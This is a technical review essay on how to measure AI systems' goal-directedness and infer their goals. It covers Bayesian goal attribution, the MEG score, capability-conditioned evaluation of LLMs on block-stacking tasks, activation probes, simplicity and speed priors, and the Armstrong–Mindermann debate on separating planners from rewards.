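The likelihood P(x | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put that pattern there. If only one of a hundred possible patterns serves u well, the chooser would almost certainly pick it. If fifty serve it equally well, each has a probability of about 1/50. Entropy would increase with almost any other pattern in the same place, which is why Oesterheld doesn't attribute a desire for entropy to everything around which it increases.

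Oesterheld then defines a pattern's welfare as the average of all utility functions, weighted by these probabilities, so he never has to pick one. The average depends on the units of each utility function, since doubling a function doubles its influence. He acknowledges this problem and sets it aside. The probabilities depend on the prior, which he calls ultimately subjective, though he suggests favouring utility functions with short descriptions. As with the twitching creature, only a low prior can keep goals tailored to the pattern from dominating the average.

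## Measures applied to language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an observer could treat every token as a decision. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token reply has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms, too many for the exact calculations that work on a small grid. The text is also a poor target variable, because almost any predictable model will fit some utility function of its own output. Researchers therefore give the model a small task in which only a few outputs count as actions, and usually take the goal from the prompt.

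The observer still has to decide how to sample from the model. *Temperature* controls how often the model produces less probable tokens. Suppose a model that answers without reasoning heads for the cheese 80% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.7, and 100% at 0. Its MEG for cheese, which measures how much better than chance the goal predicts its moves, rises from 0.19 to 0.32 to 0.69, although the model's weights stay the same.

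When a model reasons before acting, most of the randomness is in the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues point out that the probability of the chosen action's token approaches 1 once the reasoning is finished, so it is a poor measure of how uncertain the model was. They estimated the policy from how often each action occurred over ten runs per grid.

### Capability-conditioned goal-directedness

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues count only the second kind of failure as a lack of goal-directedness. Their score is

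$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{A-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here A is the model's average result on the task, $A_{\text{random}}$ is the average from acting at random, and $A_{\text{full}}$ is the highest average that any policy with the model's capabilities could reach. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the observer underestimated the model's capabilities.

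In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to divide blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm into two towers, making the shorter tower as tall as possible. In each of the three possible divisions, the shorter tower is a different single block, so choosing at random gives an average height of 7.88 cm. A model that can find only two of the divisions, selected at random, and picks the better one would average 8.87 cm. Since this is the best it can do, it scores 1. A model that can find all three but also averages 8.87 cm scores (8.87 − 7.88)/(9.35 − 7.88) = 0.67. MEG would give both models the same score if one chose each division as often as the other did.

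The paper uses four tasks, each with subtasks that the model also does separately:

| Task | What the model has to do | Separate subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimate a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two nearly equal towers | List divisions, evaluate one, pick the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers | The same three, and build given towers |
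| Combined | Do the same with unknown heights | All five |

Blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The model may take any number of measurements. In Plan and Execute, the environment replaces 20% of actions with random ones and inserts an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt 20% of the time.

Everitt and colleagues run 10,000 simulations to find what a model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. For Information Gathering, the simulation adds to each true height an error the model made when it only had to estimate heights, then stacks the two blocks that appear tallest. For the other tasks, it draws as many divisions as the model managed to list, adds the model's evaluation errors and picks the division that looks best. It then adds the model's errors in selecting and, where relevant, building.

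Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each of three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, with possible shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task that were too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built poor towers without doing so.

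The score also differed from task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly as a separate exercise but did no better than the other models at Plan and Execute, which lowered their scores. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and the ranking broadly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, but they stayed far below what its capabilities allowed.

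To test whether long conversations caused the shortfalls, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did not in some settings.

The Information Gathering score changes little with effort beyond one measurement per block. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. By a rough calculation, a model that measures each block once and stacks the two that look tallest averages about 17.25 cm, which is 90% of the possible gain over a random pair. The number of measurements is therefore a more sensitive sign of slacking than the score, and the task does little to distinguish the best models.

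The verdict also depends on treating the prompt as the model's only goal. Measuring all five blocks a second time adds only about a tenth of a centimetre to the average tower. A model with even a slight preference for short conversations might stop after one round, yet measure more when the height itself is the answer. Everitt and colleagues say that fewer measurements might have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not. However, a model that also values brevity would accept some mistakes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep answers short, and that their score covers only the prompted goal.

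The capability baseline is harder to defend, because a model can also put too little effort into the subtasks. In one run where its only task was to estimate one block's height, Gemini 1.5 Flash took only three measurements. The simulation treats the resulting error as a limit on what the model can do. Suppose one model always takes three measurements per block, while another takes 25 when estimating heights is its only task and three otherwise. They build equally good towers, but only the first scores about 1. The paper assumes that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. If so, the score measures how much effort drops in a larger task, and a model that puts equally little effort into every task still scores about 1.

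The division into subtasks matters because a model's effort can drop in one part of a task and not in another. Several models were fully goal-directed only on Cognitive Effort. The researchers state openly that they chose this division, but they say less about their decision to drop runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. An observer could instead count such a run as a failure to pursue the goal.

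### Reading goal-directedness from activations

Xu and Rivera tried to measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. They compared policies that were optimal for random rewards with policies drawn at random, then added a third group, optimal for *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere. They expected these policies to be more far-sighted, since the system may have to travel a long way to reach a reward. They also treated sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity, because a sparse reward function takes less information to specify.

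The language-model version used LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on a set of school mathematics problems. *Dense* training scored the model's prediction of every token in an answer, while *sparse* training scored only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. A classifier then learned to distinguish the resulting models by their *activations*, the numbers a network computes while processing text. On models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, the classifier ranked one-token training as sparsest, followed by ten-token and then dense training. Its accuracy was above 70% for the dense models. It also labelled a model trained on human preferences between answers as sparse, with about 66% accuracy.

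An observer who calls the result a measure of goal-directedness has to assume that sparse training makes a model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera recognise that assuming this about any training method would be circular, since it is the hypothesis they want to test. The assumption is especially weak for sparse training. If the scored tokens are a random sample, the expected sparse loss equals the dense loss, so both methods push the model towards the same behaviour, and the sparse one is noisier. (According to one passage, the code scores the last tokens instead, in which case the objectives would differ.) Sparse training also doesn't require foresight, because the model still learns the correct next token at each scored position. The classifier may instead have detected how much training signal each model received.

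Another reason to doubt the language-model experiment is that it relies on distinguishing policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense rewards. In the small simulated worlds, the classifiers could not do this well, though they could distinguish policies for sparse rewards from random policies.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to detecting goals with classifiers at all, because different systems, or different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in different ways, and a classifier trained on some examples may not recognise others. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks and tried to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They concluded that networks do not encode goals directly, but this is too strong. If the networks had hidden layers, the same function could appear in the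 weights in many equivalent forms, for example with the hidden units in a different order, so classifiers could fail on the raw weights even where activations would reveal a difference.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found such information in the activations of the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Their prompts listed two to four steps for a program to carry out, such as checking for palindromes. Among the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, they found 122 that encode the next step. Given these heads' outputs from three tokens before the code for a step began, the same model could describe the step correctly more than 90% of the time. When they inserted the outputs into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step in up to 96% of cases. Another language model judged both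 tests and gave credit for partial matches.

This is much more specific than a label of "sparse" or "dense" because it identifies what the model is about to do. But the researchers wrote the steps into the prompt, so the test doesn't show that the method can find an unstated goal. It also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from looking up the next instruction. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task and compares it with the code written so far. When they changed what the heads read from the task description partway through a step, the model switched to a different step, which supports their proposal. This partly fits Rajcic and Søgaard's view that a system's goal need not be wholly inside it. This model's goal is stored in the prompt, which an observer could leave out when defining the system.

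### Beliefs and preferences in a gridworld

Arghal and colleagues judged a model's actions against the beliefs its activations appeared to encode. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. The complete map lets an observer calculate the best moves exactly, without having to account for what the model remembers. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to performance.

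Arghal and colleagues then trained a classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. It was about 75% accurate on activations from before the model had reasoned. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true map. They attribute many failures to an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence for this is limited. More of the model's moves were optimal on the true map, with an average of 86.9% across the grid sizes. In open space, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would be optimal even on an unrelated map.

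Judging each move against the prompted goal can also hide another preference. In one grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Moves along either path count as optimal, so the share of optimal moves does not reveal a preference for the key. That share was slightly higher than in the same grid without the key (76.0% against 74.3%). The model reached the goal less often when the key was present (71.4% of runs against 75.5%), which shows that the key made a difference but not why.

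*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to MEG. The researchers used the same model and a similar task on a single 9-by-9 grid, but inferred the model's preferences instead of taking them from the prompt. Each state's value was a weighted sum of features taken from the model's activations. A softmax with β fixed at 1 turned the values of the neighbouring states into action probabilities, and the researchers chose the weights that best predicted the model's moves. Unlike MEG, this method predicts each move only from the values of states one step away, though those values can reflect later prospects.

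The fitted values predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. At points throughout the reasoning, the move the model currently favoured was optimal for the prompted goal 76.7% of the time. Several moves can be optimal at once, so these figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the one-sentence goal in the prompt describes this model better than the fitted preferences do.

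Okcu and colleagues also calculated a *belief-action gap*, which is the expected value of the best move, given the beliefs decoded from the model's activations, minus the expected value of the move the model made. The gap averaged 0.467 before reasoning and 0.268 after it. They read this as the model's actions becoming more consistent with its beliefs, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. However, they fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two averages may be in different units. MEG avoids this problem because rescaling a utility function leaves its score unchanged. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted preferences aren't the model's true value function.

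Another of their experiments shows why it matters where the observer draws the system's boundary. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, then made the model choose. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt. If the observer treats the written reasoning as part of the situation, the result shows that the final choice depends more on that text than on the grid. If the observer treats it as part of the system, the experiment has replaced part of the system, so the result is weaker evidence of how the intact model pursues the goal.

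*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) scores models using only a record of their right and wrong answers. It splits a model's error into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake, and variance, the tendency to make different ones. The share of error due to variance is the model's *error-incoherence*. The paper interprets bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but a model that has learned a false fact will also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistent error is evidence of a goal only if the observer has ruled out this explanation.

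These studies usually state the task, the goal or training label, and the standard for good performance. They rarely test a rival explanation as specific as the devices of Orseau and colleagues. For the block tasks, one rival explanation is that the model follows the rule "measure each block once, then build", which describes the Gemini 1.5 Pro run well. A model following that rule would score high on Information Gathering, so only comparing the predictions of the two explanations could show whether the goal explains anything that the rule does not.

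## Simplicity priors over goals and their dependence on a coding language

A *simplicity prior* gives goals with longer descriptions lower probability. This penalises contrived goals, such as the one that rewards a twitching creature for exactly its own twitches. The observer must choose a language for the descriptions, and that choice alone can decide which goal is most probable.

### From description length to prior odds

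Suppose the observer writes each candidate goal as a string of 0s and 1s, using a code in which no complete description is the beginning of another, such as 0, 10, 110 and 111. If a description of ℓ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, each extra bit halves the weight, and these four descriptions get ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, which add up to 1. Bédard (2025) proves in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that the weights cannot add up to more than 1 in any such code, so they can serve as prior probabilities for the goals.

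The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen *universal machine*, a computer that can imitate every other computer. A *Solomonoff prior* gives every program for every computable hypothesis a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. The prior is a theoretical ideal that can't be used directly in practice because, as Bédard proves, no program can calculate K(x) for every x.

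The prior offsets the advantage of goals that merely list the observed actions. If the twitching creature has four possible moves, a list of 100 irregular moves takes 200 bits, so a goal that rewards exactly those moves has a prior of at most $2^{-200}$. The goal predicts each move with probability 1, compared with $1/4$ for chance, so over 100 moves it gains a factor of $4^{100} = 2^{200}$, which the prior cancels. However, if the creature always moves up, "reward moving up" is a short description, so the prior hardly penalises goals that restate a simple habit.

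Enough evidence can outweigh a simplicity prior's preference for the goal with the shorter description. Suppose a mouse wants cheese and heads for it 90% of the time. The observer considers two goals, reaching the cheese and being on the right, and "cheese" takes 20 more bits to describe. The prior odds are then 2²⁰, or about a million to one, against the cheese. Trials with the cheese on the right don't change the odds, because both goals predict the same move. If the cheese is on the left and the mouse goes left, that move had probability 0.9 under the cheese goal and 0.1 under the other. Each such move multiplies the odds for the cheese by 9, which adds log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of evidence. After six of them the odds are still about 2 to 1 against the cheese, and the seventh makes them 4.6 to 1 in its favour. Each time the mouse goes the wrong way removes 3.17 bits, so the observer needs about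 nine such trials on average to favour the cheese.

### Goals that predict the same behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. If everything yellow in its world is cheese and all the cheese is yellow, the goals "yellow" and "cheese" give every move the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged after each trial. If the description of "yellow" is 3 bits shorter, a simplicity prior favours it by 8 to 1, and the odds remain 8 to 1 after any number of trials.

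Those 3 bits depend on the code. One code might use 0 for "yellow" and 1110 for "cheese". Swapping the two codewords gives an equally valid code, in which the odds are 8 to 1 for cheese. An observer with a rich vocabulary for colours and another with a rich vocabulary for food can therefore continue to disagree however long they watch the same mouse.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes a similar problem in predicting the next symbol after a run of zeros. A string of only zeros is simpler than one that starts with zeros and continues with ones on some universal machines, but more complex on others. The equivalent for goals would be a mouse that wants cheese until the end of the year and wants to avoid it afterwards. This goal seems complicated in English, but another language could have a single word for it and need a longer phrase for wanting cheese at all times.

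### The invariance theorem

The standard reply is that the language matters only up to a constant. For any two universal machines U and V (strictly, machines that can imitate any other at a fixed cost in program length), there is a number $c_{UV}$ such that

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c_{UV}\qquad\text{for every } x.$$

The proof is that any program for V becomes a program for U if one puts an interpreter for V in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the program outputs. The same argument works with U and V swapped. Bédard uses Lisp and Python as an example, and notes that the constant between them may be large but becomes irrelevant for long enough strings.

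This does not help when comparing two particular goals. Changing the language can lengthen one description by up to $c_{UV}$ and shorten the other by as much, so the gap between them can change by twice the constant. If the constant is 100 bits, the theorem allows one language to favour "yellow" by 3 bits and another to favour "cheese" by 197. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's view of the size of the constant. He expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits. He thought this was precise enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*, but it is far too coarse to compare goals whose descriptions differ by 3 bits.

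Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes an extreme case. Given an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million random bits, one can build a second machine that prints the string when its input is 0, and runs a program for the first machine when its input is a 1 followed by that program. The second machine is still universal, and every old program is only one bit longer, but the probability of the string rises from about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to more than ½.

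Ruling out such machines as unnatural would require a definition of "natural". *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests calling a machine natural if a short program can imitate it on an agreed reference machine, but calls the search for the most natural reference machine "a circular endeavor". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also objects that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by letting machines imitate one another at random and seeing which ones came up most often in the long run, but he proved that no stable long-run distribution exists over the set of all machines. Even a good definition of "natural" would not settle the mouse's goal, because a program that swaps two codewords is very short, so both codes would count as natural.

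Defenders of the theory also point out that all Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. They converge only on predictions, so two observers can agree on every future move of the mouse while one thinks it is seeking yellow and the other thinks it is seeking cheese. *Realism about the external world* (2026) adopts the stricter rule that a theory of this kind predicts only what holds for every universal machine. Under that rule, the prior would not rank goals that always imply the same behaviour, since each is favoured by some machine.

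Good predictions don't show that the ranking by simplicity is right either. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), these methods predict well because the probability they assign to any data is never lower by more than a constant factor than the probability assigned by any rival in a very broad class. The essay says it is unclear what Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, adds to this explanation. An observer who lengthened the description of "cheese" by 10 bits would still learn that the mouse wants it, after a few more informative trials.

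The choice of machine can cause more lasting problems when the system itself uses such a prior. AIXI is an idealised agent that plans using a Solomonoff prior over possible environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, because a bad choice of machine can drastically change what it does. Orseau and colleagues mention inferring AIXI's goals as the most general form of their method. An observer who did this would have to choose a machine for the agent's beliefs as well as one for describing its goals, and the first choice would affect the predicted behaviour.

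### Devices that contain a planner

Under the Solomonoff priors that Orseau and colleagues propose in principle, the device list contains every computable device, including some that work by planning. Let c be the length of an interpreter that takes a goal, works out the best actions and adds the occasional errors. (The interpreter also has to contain a computable model of the environment.) A goal of length $\ell_u$ then has a matching device of length $\ell_u+c$ that behaves identically, so

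$$M_d\ \ge\ \sum_u 2^{-(\ell_u+c)}\,\pi_u\ =\ 2^{-c}M_g,$$

where $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the probabilities that the device and agent mixtures give to the record and $\pi_u$ is the probability under goal u. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed $2^c$ to 1, however long the record.

The cap on the odds for an agent depends on the coding language. In the gridworld, the highest odds were hundreds of trillions to one, or about 49 bits. In most programming languages, a map of the grid and a planning algorithm would take more than 49 bits, so the cap would not have affected that result. But on a machine with the map and algorithm built in, specifying them might take only 3 bits. The odds for an agent could then never exceed 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89, even for a system that reached its goal perfectly a thousand times.

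The odds for a device have a similar limit. The agent list can include any deterministic device's rule, rewritten as a reward. If the device fits a record of T steps perfectly, this goal scores worse by only the few bits needed for the rewriting, plus log₂(T + 1) bits because the observer doesn't know the error rate. The log term is about 10 bits after 1,000 steps. With universal priors on both lists, neither description can score much better than the other. The experiments produced clear results partly because their short lists had no planners among the devices and no device rules among the goals.

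### Charging for computation

A *speed prior* penalises slow programs as well as long ones. The version in Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, gives a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps the weight

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t}=2^{-(\ell+\log_2 t)}.$$

Doubling the running time therefore carries the same penalty as adding one bit of length. Unlike a Solomonoff prior, this prior is computable, although computing it can take doubly exponential time. The prior still depends on a fixed reference machine.

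The penalty on a device that plans now includes its planning time. A search of 2⁶⁰ steps adds 60 bits, so the agent description can be favored over the device description by a much larger margin than before. This creates the opposite bias, because restating a device's rule as a goal now avoids the running-time penalty. Orseau and colleagues correct for this by doubling the penalty on a goal's length, which changes the goal's weight from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$.

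Whether squaring works depends on which speed prior the observer uses. Suppose a device has a 30-bit program that takes about a million (2²⁰) steps to produce 100 outputs. Restating its rule as a goal takes 35 bits, and the unknown error rate adds another 7 bits to the agent description. The table omits constant factors, and the observer prefers the description with the lower total.

| Prior on devices | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Cost as an agent, weight squared |
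|---|---|---|---|
| Filan and colleagues' version | 30 + 20 = 50 bits | 35 + 7 = 42 bits | 70 + 7 = 77 bits |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber's original version | 60 + 20 = 80 bits | 35 + 7 = 42 bits | 70 + 7 = 77 bits |

Squaring the weight reverses the result in favour of the device in the first row, but the second row still favours the agent. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's earlier speed prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weight of $2^{-2\ell}/t$, which already counts a device's length twice. Squaring the weight on goals then only makes the length penalty equal for goals and devices, and planning still carries no penalty. The squaring may have come from this earlier prior, although Orseau and colleagues cite both versions.

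The correction also penalises real goals. A 40-bit goal now carries an 80-bit penalty, and the observer would need 13 more observations as informative as the mouse's to make up the difference. A more direct solution would be to penalise agents for their planning time too. But a planning device's penalty would then exceed the agent's by only the interpreter's length, plus a little for running more slowly, so the cap on the agent's odds would return. The observer has to decide how much of an agent's planning to leave unpenalised, and that decision determines how large the agent's advantage can be.

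### Restricting the targets instead

MEG has no penalty for complexity, because MacDermott and colleagues exclude contrived goals through the choice of target variables instead.

A simplicity prior and a restricted choice of targets behave differently as evidence accumulates. For the mouse that often misses the cheese on the right, adding its final position to the targets raised the score by about 0.24 bits per run. If the goal that depends on position took 20 more bits to describe than the plain goal, a simplicity prior would favour the plain goal for roughly the first 85 runs and the position-dependent one after that. Leaving position out of the targets excludes the position-dependent goal permanently. This is an advantage if the mouse is merely clumsy on the right, but if it does care about position, more data will not correct the observer's mistake.

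An observer also cannot subtract a description length directly from MEG. MEG is an average over a policy's runs, while a description length is counted once, so the observer would first have to decide how many runs to spread it over.

### What new environments can separate

A simplicity prior may favor one of two goals that fit the data equally well only because of the coding language chosen, but a new experiment can distinguish them. If white cheese is placed beside a yellow block of wood, the goals "yellow" and "cheese" predict opposite moves. If the mouse takes the cheese, the odds shift toward "cheese" by a factor of 9, which slightly more than cancels an 8 to 1 prior for "yellow".

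Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also slightly value another square, y, and pass through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the route. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which partly reveals how much it values each square.

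Their general procedure assumes that the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. Then, for every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. The best state has reward 1 and the worst 0, so if the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, the state's reward is 0.3. The experimenter can test all the states at once and halve the range of possible rewards each time, so 100 states need about 20 experiments for an accuracy of 0.01.

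Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where the highest reward was 10. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they tried gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for some square's reward. An experimenter who can choose several mazes learns more, but still can't distinguish two goals that differ only in situations no available maze can produce. For example, nobody can run a trial before January that distinguishes wanting cheese from wanting cheese only until the end of the year.

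How the states are described also limits what the procedure can reveal. The procedure rearranges the routes between a fixed set of states and finds the reward of each. If one of those states is "at the yellow cheese", the experimenter can learn exactly how much the mouse values being there, but not whether it values the colour or the food. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs separate states for white cheese and yellow wood, and a way to present the mouse with both.

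The guarantee also requires an agent that always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching an agent in more environments may not reveal its goals if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

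## Whether simplicity can separate a system's goals from its planning errors

A mouse that walks past the cheese may not want it, or it may want it and have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could tell which, even after learning everything the mouse would ever do. In their framework, behaviour comes from a hidden reward function R and a hidden *planner* p, which is the procedure, rational or not, that turns R into a policy. The observer knows only the policy, p(R), and has to infer a pair (p, R) that would produce it.

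### Several explanations of one mouse

Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right, and the room is light or dark. The mouse goes to the cheese in the light and always goes left in the dark. The last two columns give the rewards for going left and right under two reward functions.

| Situation | Mouse goes | Reward for cheese | Reward for doing what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, cheese on the left | left | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
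| Light, cheese on the right | right | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Dark, cheese on the left | left | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Dark, cheese on the right | left | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Most people would say that the mouse wants cheese and falls back on a habit when it can't see. This is the *intended pair*: the cheese reward, with a planner that takes the better action in the light and goes left in the dark. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three other pairs, which they call degenerate, from the policy alone:

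- An indifferent planner outputs "left, right, left, left" whatever the reward function, and the reward is 0 everywhere.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function is the one in the last column.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is the last column with its signs reversed, so that the mouse's actual move earns −1 and the other move 0.

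All three produce the same four moves. Reversing both the goal and the planner in the intended pair also produces them. The mouse then hates cheese, and its planner picks the worse action in the light and goes left in the dark.

More generally, any reward function fits any policy under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. This mouse has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. If the observer thinks a planner is equally likely to turn a given reward function into any of them, the observed policy has probability 1/16 under every reward function. By Bayes' rule, seeing the policy then doesn't change the observer's beliefs about the reward.

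A policy chosen for the wrong reward function can earn little under the right one. *Regret* is how much less a policy earns than the best possible policy under a given reward function. Suppose a helper must either give the mouse cheese or take it away, and earns 1 for the choice the mouse prefers and −1 for the other. The wrong choice has a regret of 2, the maximum. Tossing a coin earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1. No strategy has a lower worst-case regret.

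Every policy has at least half the maximum regret under some reward function. A policy's regret under a reward function R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is half that gap or more. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the general result in 2017 for agents that receive corrupted rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to unknown planners. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, saw little novelty in this result and considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

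### Adding a simplicity prior

The usual response to such results is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity and argue that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help.

The argument starts with the shortest program for a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, that fits the policy. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, and a few more instructions, such as "ignore the reward and output this policy", turn the policy into a degenerate pair. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair, where c is the length of the extra instructions. Reversing the signs of both halves of the intended pair also changes its length by at most c.

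These results are theorems, but they are weak unless c is small, and c depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions adds more than c bits, and they leave how small c should be to intuition. They admit that a contrived language could make the intended pair by far the simplest.

Even if c is only 20, a degenerate pair can be a million times less probable than the simplest pair and still satisfy the theorem. If the intended pair were the simplest, a simplicity prior could therefore strongly favor it over the degenerate pairs. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the intended pair to be clearly longer than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is and give three arguments.

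The main argument is that the intended pair contains information about errors. A planner and a reward function together determine the regret in every situation. For the intended pair, regret is 0 in three of the mouse's situations and 1 in the fourth, while for the degenerate pairs it is the same in all four. For humans, the pattern of regret would be very detailed. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of every such effect.

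They also argue that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so any decomposition carries information about whoever made it. Finally, nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

The version the reviewers read included the extra length in a formal assumption, with a margin of five times a constant like c. According to NIPS, one reviewer called this a strong assumption without a justification, but the authors' response later satisfied the reviewer.

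Penalising running time doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs either. The indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy planner has to check each action, so with two actions it runs the policy twice, which adds one bit to the penalty under Filan and colleagues' speed prior. Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because one degenerate pair has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple planners.

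### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the proofs but objected to the arguments for the conjecture. He pointed out that the intended pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy might be to write the intended pair and run its planner on its reward function. Each degenerate pair would then be the intended pair plus a few instructions.

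The mouse faces four situations, so a list of its moves takes only 4 bits. Any explanation that involves cheese takes more, so the degenerate pairs are simpler. If the cheese could be in any of a thousand places in a maze, the list would be long, and the shortest program for the policy might well contain a route planner and the location of the cheese.

Kokotajlo also thought that the argument proved too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions. One could instead leave the initial conditions blank and have a law that this history happens, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have a law that does nothing. Both explanations are only slightly longer than the simplest one, for the same reason as before, and we can't use either to work out what would have happened if conditions had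 been different. Most philosophers of science would not conclude from this that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics.

In the discussion that followed, Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict events, including the results of experiments that nobody has run. The equivalent of those predictions for a human is the complete policy, which the observer is assumed to have. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists would be finished, whereas the observer would still have to divide the policy into a planner and a reward. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need their division, to work out what would have happened under other conditions.

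Another participant identified a more useful difference in the number of examples available to the observer. The laws of physics turn each state of the world into the next, so a record of events contains an enormous number of examples of the same laws acting on different inputs. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, but the observer has only one policy, never sees the reward function, and has no examples of the same planner working on a different reward.

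Armstrong also defended the argument about errors, saying that because the intended pair generates both the policy and the pattern of errors, its program must be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what it is meant to prove, since the pattern might add almost nothing to the program's length. Both points are right, and the disagreement is about how many bits it takes to specify the errors given the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong took the failure to find a simple method for specifying them as evidence that the number is large. That is weak evidence, because nobody has the shortest program for a human policy to try such a method on.

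The conjecture therefore remains open, and the answer probably varies between systems. For a program written as a search algorithm plus a scoring rule, the intended pair may well be close to the shortest description. There is less reason to expect this of an animal, whose brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity is not enough for humans, partly because the shortest account of human behaviour would probably have many components, and people would have to debate which to count as goals.

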